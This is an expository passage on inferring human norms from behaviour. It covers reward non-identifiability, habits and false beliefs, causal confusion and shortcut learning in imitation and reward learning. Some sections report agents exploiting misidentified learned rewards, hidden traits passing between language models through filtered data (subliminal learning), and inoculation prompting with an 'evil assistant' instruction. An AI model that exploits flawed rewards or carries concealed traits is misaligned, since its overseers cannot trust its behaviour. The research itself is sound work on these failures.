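| Chosen features (Jang and colleagues) | Whatever the listed features can explain | The remainder | A courier hurries so as not to keep customers waiting, which looks like wanting to finish the round. |
| Shared across people, as the task (Chen and colleagues) | What all demonstrators have in common | Differences between them | Every cook washes their hands, so this becomes part of the recipe. |
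| Shared across people, as the constraint (Shah and colleagues) | Each group's preferences | Places that nobody enters | One cook avoids meat on principle, which looks like a matter of taste. |
| Shared across tasks | What changes with the task | What stays the same | Drivers can box in a neighbour only when they park, so leaving room looks like part of parking. |
| Labelled values (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | Weights on values labelled as goals | Weights on values labelled as norms | A driver avoids a slow street by a school for the children's sake, but the list has only fuel, comfort and time, so this looks like hurry. |

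In all five cases, a robot that receives a new task reward and keeps only the "norm" would drop the behaviour. Applying two rules to the same recordings can expose some of these mistakes. For example, if the cooks each make several dishes, comparing people assigns handwashing to the task because everyone does it, while comparing dishes assigns it to the norm because they do it whatever they are cooking. Together, the two results show that handwashing can't be specific to one recipe or to one person's style.

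## Can a norm be told apart from a habit or a mistake?

The cooks who wash their hands before every dish may be following a norm. They may also do it out of habit, triggered by seeing the sink, or because they wrongly believe that the dough won't rise otherwise. A method that explains all behaviour by reward will give handwashing a positive reward in all three cases. To tell whether the cooks are following a norm, an observer has to know something about how people get from what they want to what they do.

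In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy, including any noise, habits, biases and false beliefs that affect the result. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a planner, such as soft-optimal choice at a given temperature, and infers only the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without assuming a planner.

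### Any reward fits any behaviour

Let p be a planner and p(R) the policy it produces from the reward R. For any policy π and reward R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can be defined that returns π whatever the reward. Someone who walks around the lawn may therefore hate stepping on grass, love it or not care, depending on the planner.

Watching people in more environments doesn't help here, though it can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. If people behave differently when the path is icy, the planner can contain a different rule for icy days. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings would add nothing.

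Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from work on corrupted reward signals to show how badly a robot could do. For any policy the robot adopts, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

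When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three absurd pairs are always close to the simplest. For a walker who always takes the path and always taps the gatepost, these pairs are:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
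|---|---|---|
| Produces the walker's policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The walker wants nothing, and all the behaviour is habit. |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | The walker wants to take the path and tap the post for their own sake. |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | The walker dislikes everything they do and always picks the worst option. |

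If an observer assumes the reward is zero everywhere, even keeping off the grass counts as a habit, and the observer would discard every real norm. If the observer instead assumes that everything the walker does earns a reward of 1, even the tap counts as something the walker wants, and the observer would copy every habit.

These pairs are simple because adding a few lines to a program for any pair that fits, including the true one, turns it into a program for an absurd pair. The original program runs the true planner on the true reward to get the policy, and the extra lines put that policy into one of the forms in the table. If the true pair takes 10,000 lines, the absurd ones might take 10,010. Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the planner's response to it also gives a pair of almost the same length, in which people want the opposite of what they really want. This assumes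 a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is a single character.

So simplicity can't favour the true pair by much. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every human bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

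This part of the argument is weaker. If brains really do contain something like a reward and a planner, the true pair can be very complex and still be part of the shortest description of human behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the true pair to compute the policy. But a difference of a few lines is a poor basis for deciding what people value, and the pair with reversed signs would still be almost as short as the true one.

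### What a known task reward adds

The theorem still holds when the task reward, r_task, is known. An observer can add any normative reward r_norm to it, even zero, and still find a planner that produces the observed behaviour from the total.

Suppose people in the garden hold no norm and choose *worse* actions more often, with a temperature of 1. The lawn is worth 10 and the path 8, so the log-odds of taking the path are 10 − 8 = 2, and 88% of people take it. This explanation therefore fits the recordings at the gate as well as one in which people hold a norm worth 4 and choose better actions more often.

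Walkers' choices between the two gravel paths, which have task rewards of 8 and 7, can rule out the hypothesis that people plan perversely. Under that hypothesis, only 27% of walkers would take the better path, so if 73% take it, people clearly tend to choose better actions. Knowing the task reward is useful because it lets us see how people plan where the norm doesn't apply.

But both sets of recordings also fit a planner that is sensible at the gravel paths and follows a fixed routine at the garden gate. To rule this out, the observer must assume that people plan the same way in both places, which is doubtful for habits because they are tied to particular situations.

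Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative assumptions", because they concern what people value or what counts as rational, and they can't be deduced from behaviour alone. People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share such assumptions.

### Learning the planner

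In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019; not the group that developed MOCI) tested two assumptions that might be enough. One is that the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks, and the other is that people are close to optimal. Both versions also assume that people plan the same way in similar environments.

One example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A learner that treats mistakes only as random noise can't distinguish a student who wanted to finish earlier but underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later but overestimated it. If the learner has data on how the student misjudged other tasks with known rewards, it can correct for the bias.

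The tests used simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes. Some were optimal, some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve kinds in total. A neural network served as the planner, and the learner adjusted the reward until the network reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward an optimal agent would earn by following the learned reward.

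| How the learner obtained its planner | Reward earned, average over twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect optimality | 67.0% |
| Assumed soft-optimality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started near optimality, then learned planner and reward together | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and reward together with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The learner that made no assumption about rationality learned nearly useless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the demonstrator was optimal, this learner correctly predicted 72% of actions in mazes with new walls, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimality. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a learner has separated what people want from how they plan.

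Learning the planner also reduced performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, a learner using an exact planning calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for one using a network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

That conclusion now looks too pessimistic. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using many examples where the reward is known. With 5,000 examples, the network came close to the maximum score on the same mazes for every kind of demonstrator. In another test, the demonstrations showed a simulated robot arm only reaching towards a target, without picking anything up. An agent trained on the inferred reward picked up and moved the object, and scored 0.82 for closeness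 to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward.

The method works only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. To learn norms, it also needs examples that include the normative reward, so someone must already have separated norms from habits. Where norms and habits produce identical behaviour, more data won't help. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method predicts the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour. If half the people who walk round a lawn hold a norm worth 4 and the other half do it from habit, the method will infer a norm worth 2, which is wrong for both groups.

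### Habit as a default policy

An observer can also include habit as a separate part of the model. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) treat habit as a starting distribution over a person's intentions, which a goal then shifts. Their model penalises large shifts, so a person departs from habit only as far as the goal makes worthwhile. They tested it on a simulated robot, not on people.

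Applied directly to actions, the same idea gives a *default policy*, π₀(a | s), which is what the person would do without weighing outcomes. If the person maximises reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that default, the choice rule becomes

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

When the default π₀ gives every action the same probability, this is the ordinary soft-optimal rule. Otherwise, π₀ has the same effect on behaviour as an extra reward of τ log π₀(a | s). A learner whose model leaves out habit will therefore count habit as part of the reward.

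In the lawn example, let h be the default log-odds of going round, and n the value of the norm. The observed log-odds are 2, so

2 = h + (8 + n − 10)/τ, which gives n = τ(2 − h) + 2

At a temperature of 1 with no habit, the norm is worth 4, as before. If h is 2, the norm is worth 2. If h is 4, it is worth nothing, because people would take the path 98% of the time by default, and some walk on the grass because that route is shorter. If h is 6, people seem to like walking on grass, and only habit keeps them off it.

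Varying the errand doesn't help. In repeated IRL, changing the cost of the detour, c, revealed the size of the residual. With a habit in the model, the log-odds of taking the path are

h + (n − c)/τ

This is a straight line when plotted against c. Its slope, −1/τ, gives the temperature, but its intercept gives only the sum h + n/τ. At a temperature of 1, a norm alone (n = 4) and a habit alone (h = 4) both have an intercept of 4, so they predict the same share of people on the path for every value of c.

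Changing how carefully people deliberate would separate their preferences from habit, as long as the habit term h stayed the same. For example, if taking more care lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, preferences would count twice as much and the habit would count the same as before.

| Explanation | Intercept at τ = 1 | Share on the path, c = 2 | Intercept at τ = 0.5 | Share on the path, c = 2 |
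|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm worth 4, no habit | 4 | 88% | 8 | 98% |
| Norm worth 2, habit of 2 | 4 | 88% | 6 | 88% |
| No norm, habit of 4 | 4 | 88% | 4 | 50% |

An observer could vary the detour under both conditions, estimate each temperature from the slope, and compare the intercepts. These figures were calculated from the model, not measured in an experiment.

The assumption that h stays fixed is the weak point, because careful thought may well weaken a habit as well as reduce noise. In that case the intercept would rise less than it should, and the observer would underestimate the norm. A rise would still be evidence that people prefer the path, because deliberation is unlikely to *strengthen* a habit. But they might prefer it for its roses rather than because of a norm.

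### Removing the point of the behaviour

Psychologists test for habits by making an outcome less valuable, as Neal and colleagues did with stale popcorn. To test a norm this way, an observer has to devalue what the norm protects. Suppose the owner replaces the lawn with artificial turf that looks the same, and tells everyone. If people kept off the lawn to protect the grass, the norm no longer has a purpose, and the share taking the path should fall from 88% to 12% at a temperature of 1. If they kept off out of habit, the share should stay at 88%, because the gate still looks the same.

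An experimenter can also reverse the test by keeping the real grass and moving the gate. A norm about grass applies equally at the new gate, but a habit that depended on the old gate should weaken, as the popcorn habit did outside the cinema.

Neither test can identify every norm. Someone who thinks it wrong to walk on another person's lawn, whatever it is made of, will go round the artificial turf too. Carrying on after the outcome has lost its value is a standard sign of habit, but a person who follows a rule for its own sake would do the same. The person following the rule would also go round from the new gate, so moving the gate helps to tell a rule from a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that a misunderstanding can look like a habit, so the observer should also check that people understood and believed the news about the turf.

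### Does yesterday's choice matter?

Habits grow with repetition, so a record of the same people over time might reveal them. Economists have a similar problem with unemployment, since people who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. In work published in 1981, James Heckman distinguished between unemployment itself making later unemployment more likely (true state dependence) and people differing in lasting ways that affect both years (spurious state dependence).

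Lasting differences in how much people care about grass can look like habit. Suppose half the walkers care a lot and take the path instead of crossing the lawn 98% of the time, while the others take it 78% of the time. Together they take it 88% of the time. No walker's choice affects their next one, yet people who took the path yesterday take it today 89% of the time, and people who crossed the lawn yesterday take it only 80% of the time. This is because most of those who crossed belong to the group that cares less.

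Following each person for several weeks would reveal this, because within one person's record yesterday's choice would make no difference. An experiment would be more convincing. The owner could fence off the lawn on randomly chosen mornings for a month, so that some regular visitors had to take the path and others didn't. If the first group still took the path more often after the owner removed the fence, repetition alone would have changed their behaviour.

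A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a twenty-year habit may already be as strong as it will ever get, in which case another month of practice would add nothing. State dependence isn't unique to habits either, since someone the owner told off yesterday has a reason to take the path today.

### Who is watching, and what do they expect?

A social norm depends on beliefs about other people, so an observer could test for one by truthfully telling walkers that most of the neighbours now cut across the owner's land and that the owner doesn't mind. The norm should then weaken, while a habit such as tapping the gatepost should continue. A moral rule should also persist, so this test can identify social norms but not norms in general.

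Comparing people who are alone with people who have company is easier to do, but the results are harder to interpret. An audience may remind people of a norm, but it may also make them think harder. If thinking harder lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the share on the path rises from 88% to 98% among people with a norm worth 4, although the norm is no stronger. Among people with only a habit, the share falls to 50%. The observer would have to vary the detour in both conditions to measure the temperature before drawing any conclusion about the norm.

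People giving demonstrations are nearly always observed, even if only by a camera. If they know that a robot will learn from them, they may follow norms they would normally ignore, so the robot may overestimate how strongly they hold those norms.

### What the walkers believe

A false belief, like a habit, can produce the same behaviour as a norm. Suppose nobody objects to people walking on the grass, but people wrongly think the lawn is boggy and that they have a 40% chance of getting stuck and never reaching the door. To them, crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 2 less than the path. At a temperature of 1, 88% take the path. An observer who knows the lawn is firm, and assumes the walkers know it too, will infer a norm that lowers the value of crossing by 4.

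Making the errand more important would reveal the mistake, while changing only the length of the detour might not. Suppose reaching the door is worth 10 more by either route. Of the people following a norm or a habit, 88% still take the path, because the difference in value between the routes hasn't changed. People who believe in the bog now have more to lose by getting stuck. To them, crossing seems worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the path 18, so 99.8% of them take the path. Showing people that the lawn is firm would be an even simpler test, since it should remove the false belief without changing norms or habits.

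Different combinations of beliefs and wants can produce the same behaviour, which can completely hide what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. If she wants to win money and judges Bob's hand by the odds, she will call his bet because she expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges his hand by his confidence, she will also call, because she expects to lose. Her action is the same even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Watching her play when she could see Bob's cards would help, but an observer would still have to assume that she reasons sensibly about what she sees.

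*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is more cautious. It assumes that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, so it works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation under all the models that fit, rather than choosing one. An observer of the garden might conclude that people who learn the lawn is firm could either cross it or go around it.

Some false beliefs are part of the norm itself. If the women in Bicchieri's veiling example learned that most of the others dislike the veil too, the norm could collapse.

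Newcomers to a place also make mistakes that they later correct. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer while a person is still learning what is rewarding. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best, essentially by copying the latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is. A newcomer who soon settles on the path therefore gives only a bound on the norm, as the perfect walker did.

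The observer can recover more from a person whose choices stay noisy while they learn. If the person is soft-optimal for their current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth quickly enough, the observer can infer the rewards, up to a known normalisation, from how often the person chooses each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature and that the learner receives the true reward after each action. In practice, a newcomer may cross a lawn for months before anyone objects.

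### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

Nobody will ever have an exact model of human planning, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in small random environments and in a driving task. When a learner assumed that these people's errors were random, its inferences were sometimes worse than the beliefs it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a bigger one farther away. A learner that assumes random errors concludes that the distant reward can't be much bigger.

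The learner often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. This suggests that including a rough default policy for habits may be better than leaving it out. Chan and colleagues also found that biases can make behaviour more informative if the learner models them correctly. In the garden, for example, a norm worth 8 would keep 99.8% of people on the path, which makes its size hard to measure. If people also had a known habit of cutting across, with h = −4, 88% would take the path, and an observer could measure the norm much more accurately.

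Theoretical results are less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in a learned reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies correctly, to 1. They prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, where the learned reward has little to do with the true one. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about the transitions people plan with, which covers false beliefs such as the one about the bog.

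A reward can contain large terms that cancel only under the assumed model. Suppose a candidate reward subtracts 392 for entering some state and adds 400 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later 400 is worth 392, so the terms cancel. If the person's real discount factor is 0.99, the 400 is worth 396, and visiting the state brings a net gain of 4, as much as the norm about the grass. Wrong assumptions about beliefs can cause the same problem. Suppose a reward gives 1,000 for crossing when the owner is watching and −1,000 when the owner isn't. It averages zero if the walkers think the owner watches half the time, but 4 if they think the owner watches 50.2% of the time.

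These are worst cases, and they need implausibly large rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid them, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. A limit on the size of any single reward would exclude both examples.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can greatly change the ranking of policies when people are almost indifferent. If the observed share taking the path is 51% but the true share is 49%, the observer ranks the two routes in the wrong order. The error is less serious when the task reward is known, at least for a single choice. With a temperature of 1 and no habit, it changes the estimated norm only from 1.96 to 2.04.

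Overlooking a habit can distort the estimated norm far more, even without extreme rewards. Since n = τ(2 − h) + 2, each unit of habit that the observer overlooks adds τ to the estimate. At a temperature of 1, overlooking a habit of strength 4 is enough to account for the entire estimated norm about the grass.

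## When do learners copy incidental behaviour?

Overlooking habit also distorts what a learner makes of the gatepost, which walkers tap 95% of the time although it is worth nothing to the task. Suppose the learner gives each tap a weight w in the reward. Tapping doesn't affect which route people take, so at a temperature of 1 the model predicts that they tap with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Maximum-entropy IRL, the standard method based on the soft-optimal choice rule, adjusts each weight until the model shows the feature as often as the demonstrators do. With w = 0 the model taps half the time, so the weight goes up. With w = 2 it taps 88% of the time, which is still too seldom. The two match at

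w = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9

An agent that maximises this reward would give up to 2.9 units of task value for a tap. If its next errand started at the back door, it would walk round to the front gate to tap whenever the detour lost less than that, while people who tap only because it takes no extra effort would not. In the recordings, tapping never required anyone to give anything up, so the learner has inferred how much people would give up to tap from how regularly they do it.

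This conversion gives the largest weights to the most automatic behaviour. If 99% of walkers tapped the post, the tap would be worth 4.6, more than the norm about the grass. If all of them did, the estimate would keep growing until some other setting in the algorithm stopped it, because no finite weight would fit best. An agent can also tap more than once, and three taps earn 8.8, more than the 8 for reaching the door by the path.

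### Responding to the wrong cue

A learner that copies actions without inferring a reward can associate the right action with the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A driver brakes for a pedestrian, which turns on a dashboard light. A network trained on images of the windscreen and dashboard can predict braking from the light alone and fit the recordings well, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. Covering the dashboard in the images would force the network to predict braking from the pedestrian.

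They reproduced this error, now usually called *causal confusion*, in five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. One group of learners could see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other group had the same networks and demonstrations but couldn't see the previous action. Learners that saw it needed many more demonstrations to match the other group's performance, or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the other group but played worse.

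An earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, cited by de Haan and colleagues, showed the same pattern. A learner that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert more accurately than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Better analysis of the recordings may not show which variables the expert used. For the hill-climbing car, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each variable added to what the previous situation and action revealed about the expert's action. The irrelevant variable scored 0.027 bits, higher than the two the expert used, which scored 0.013 and 0.019. Each situation follows almost entirely from the one before, so even the real causes add very little information.

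A learner can attach a norm to the wrong cue in the same way. If every lawn in the recordings has a sign beside it, a robot may learn to go round signs rather than lawns. It would then keep off the grass in all the recorded gardens but walk across a lawn that has no sign.

### Repeating the previous action

Causally confused agents often learn to repeat their previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who brakes until a traffic light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every moment except the one when the driver switches from braking to accelerating, but if it controls the car itself, it keeps braking and never sets off.

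They looked for this "copycat problem" in six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities, so the learner had to compare the last two observations to tell how the robot was moving, which also let it work out the previous action. They then tested how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six cases, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

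Newer policies can have the opposite fault of relying too little on past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that policies trained to output a single best guess still rely on past actions too much, while diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one, rely on them too little. By the same kind of predictability test, the diffusion policies' actions depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times less than the experts' did. Training these policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones roughly tripled their success rate when they used long histories.

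Some norms require a robot to remember the past. For example, it can't return a ladder to its owner without remembering who lent it. But a longer memory also contains more coincidental patterns that the robot might learn. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often makes robot imitation worse, so it gives the policy only a few meaningful moments from the past.

### Learned rewards that pass the test and fail in use

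In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in rewards learned from comparisons. A simulated judge used the true reward to pick the better of two trajectories. After 52,326 comparisons, the learned rewards ranked new pairs of trajectories almost perfectly, but agents trained on those rewards did badly.

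| Task for a robot arm | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The arm was supposed to reach a target, but it folded up and spun instead. In the training trajectories, faster arms had done slightly better on average, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus barely affected how those trajectories were ranked. But the agent could spin much faster than any arm in the training data, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed the reward for reaching the target. The spinning agent scored 45.0 under the learned reward and a successful one scored 3.4, so the learned reward was at fault, not the agent's ability to maximise it.

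The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where moving forwards brought it closer to the mouth, so the learner had learned to reward moving forwards.

Leaving out irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching arm. It didn't help the feeding robot, because that robot's mistake concerned the position of the spoon, which is a relevant input. A robot given a carefully chosen list of features, like the one Jang and colleagues ask for, could therefore still learn to keep left instead of keeping off the grass, even if the list excluded the gatepost.

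### Robot policies trained on large datasets

These coincidences can persist even in a large collection of demonstrations that different people recorded in different places. Open X-Embodiment, for example, has more than a million episodes from many robotics groups. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that three policies trained on it went to pick up a can of coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks come from different parts of the dataset. Relying on task-irrelevant features in this way is called *shortcut learning*.

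Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect the data. Each group records a few tasks with a few camera positions, so the camera's viewpoint reveals whose data it is, and therefore which tasks are likely. For two groups with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the dependence between task and viewpoint as

4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within each group's data, in bits. If each group has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each group, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

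However, the viewpoint still shows exactly which group made the recording. More variety within each group makes this clue less informative relative to everything else that varies, but only overlap between the groups can remove it. Variety can even do harm, as when Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in one simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

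*APT* (2026) explains why training favours such shortcuts in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. If the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss at most ε higher than one that reads it. Ignoring the instruction is also simpler, so training tends to produce policies that do so.

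Recent models still have this problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when familiar objects were rearranged, some policies reached for the top object even when the instruction named the other object's colour. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, reduced the reliance on shortcuts by training a policy to find what stayed the same across altered versions of the same trajectories. On a benchmark with changed visual conditions, their policy succeeded in 69.1% of trials, 11.4 percentage points more than the strongest competitor.

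None of these experiments involved norms, but pooling data could plausibly cause similar confusion about norms. If demonstrators always close cupboard doors in a laboratory where the camera is mounted high up, and never do in another where it is mounted lower, a robot trained on data from both might learn to close the doors only when its own camera is high up.

### Language-model agents

Developers often train language-model agents by having a stronger model carry out tasks and then fine-tuning a weaker one to reproduce the transcripts. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents learn what the actions do or only what they are called. They renamed the actions, for example from "click" to "press", and left everything else unchanged, including the description of what each action did.

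On a simulated shopping site, the score of the fine-tuned agent AgentLM-14B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the action names were replaced with synonyms, and to 3.1 when they were replaced with arbitrary symbols. In a similar case, an agent kept trying to "click" even though the site repeatedly listed the valid actions. GPT-3.5, which had not been trained on AgentLM's fine-tuning transcripts, scored 46 with the original names, 56 with synonyms and 51 with symbols. Renaming the actions therefore hadn't made the task harder in general, although GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36 to 1 with symbols.

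Other agents copied much less. After fine-tuning on a different set of transcripts, Qwen3-8B went from 10.8 to 86.4 on a version of the shopping task, and it still scored 80.4 and 84.7 with the new names, so most of what it had learned was useful. On a set of science tasks, however, its score fell from 86.2 to 67.1 and 59.5 with the new names. How much an agent copies evidently depends on the task and on the training, including its length. In one case, early training on database tasks raised the score with the old names but lowered it with the new ones, and later training partly reversed the drop. A developer who tracked only the score with the old names could easily have stopped training too soon.

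Reinforcement learning can also produce such errors. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way respond to superficial cues. Words associated with a tool raised the rate of unnecessary calls to it by up to 39%.

Demonstrations by a model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in them. In *subliminal learning*, an experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to have some trait, for example to love owls, and asks it to continue lists of numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the next steps, in which the experimenter filters out any reference to the trait, trains a "student" on the filtered lists, and compares it with a student trained on lists from an ordinary model. The student trained on the teacher's lists can still acquire the love of owls.

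The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student started as the same model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student mostly learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that reproduces the teacher's bias. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad enough range of subjects. So deleting every tap from a model's demonstrations might not remove the preference for tapping. The risk seems much smaller with recordings of people, who don't share a starting point with the learner.

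### Testing which cues matter

A learner can find the right cue by trying the alternatives. de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act as many policies, each ignoring a different set of inputs. They then ran these policies and kept the one that earned the most reward. For the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, a few dozen trial runs were enough to do nearly as well as learners that had never seen the misleading input. The method also improved play in all three Atari games.

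Selecting policies by reward is risky when the reward covers only the task. In the garden example, a policy that crosses the lawn earns 2 more than one that takes the path, so selection would favour dropping the norm of staying off the lawn. Tapping the gatepost doesn't change the reward, so selection would not favour dropping that habit.

Asking the expert avoids this problem, because the expert's answers reflect norms as well as the task. de Haan and colleagues asked only about situations where the candidate policies disagreed most, which improved both the car and the hopping robot after a small number of questions. DAgger, a common method that asks the expert about situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of questions for the car and tens of thousands for the robot to achieve similar rewards. But the targeted questions didn't work in the Atari games, where agreement with the expert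 poorly predicted how well a policy played. An expert who taps out of habit may also say "tap" when asked what to do at the gate.

The following results show how much several remedies helped.

| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the previous action (Wen and colleagues) | Reward of a walking robot | 592 | 1,296 |
| DAgger, 100 questions | Same robot | 592 | 701 |
| DAgger, 1,000 questions | Same robot | 592 | 2,170 |
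| Recording a third object from both cameras (Xing and colleagues) | Success of a real arm on new pairings of camera and instruction | 20% | 75% |
| Generating images from the other camera's viewpoint | Same arm | 20% | 55% |

The expert walking robot earned 2,428, so only the result with 1,000 questions came close. Wen and colleagues' own method trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trains the policy to make that prediction harder. The second network also receives the next action as input, so the policy loses only information about the past that it doesn't need. This method requires no questions, but someone has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. It also didn't significantly improve performance when the robot learned from images.

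Tien and colleagues tried to improve their learned rewards by adding comparisons involving ten new trajectories from the agent in each of 50 rounds, but the agent still performed poorly. Penalising it for straying from familiar situations made things worse.

The third object helped the real arm because both cameras had recorded it, so the viewpoint no longer determined the instruction. Xing and colleagues have not shown that this works for a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies each run's starting state and uses the results to hide misleading inputs. The method needs neither an expert nor a known reward, but its tests covered only two simple simulated tasks. As *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out, researchers have usually had to find a separate fix for each kind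 of causal confusion, and nobody has shown that a fix for one kind works for another.

When training a language model, developers can label unwanted behaviour by adding an instruction that asks for it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaving the instruction out afterwards. This is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions which bring out the behaviour more strongly before training tend to leave less of it afterwards. But a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows that the behaviour can return when the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, resembles the training instruction. Developers must also know which behaviour to label, and this is what an observer of the garden is trying to work out.

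### Different demonstrators and costly taps

Recording different people can reveal which behaviour is local. Suppose half the recordings come from visitors who have never seen the garden, and who tap the post only 5% of the time. Half of all walkers then tap, and the learned weight on tapping falls from 2.9 to 0. But if the visitors also don't know to keep off the grass, 88% of them cross the lawn. Half of all walkers then take the path, so pooling the recordings also lowers the estimated norm, from 4 to 2.

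*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) keeps groups of demonstrations separate and looks for a reward that holds across all of them. This should work well if the groups share the norm but differ in their habits. If they differ in both, the learner may discard the norm along with the habits.

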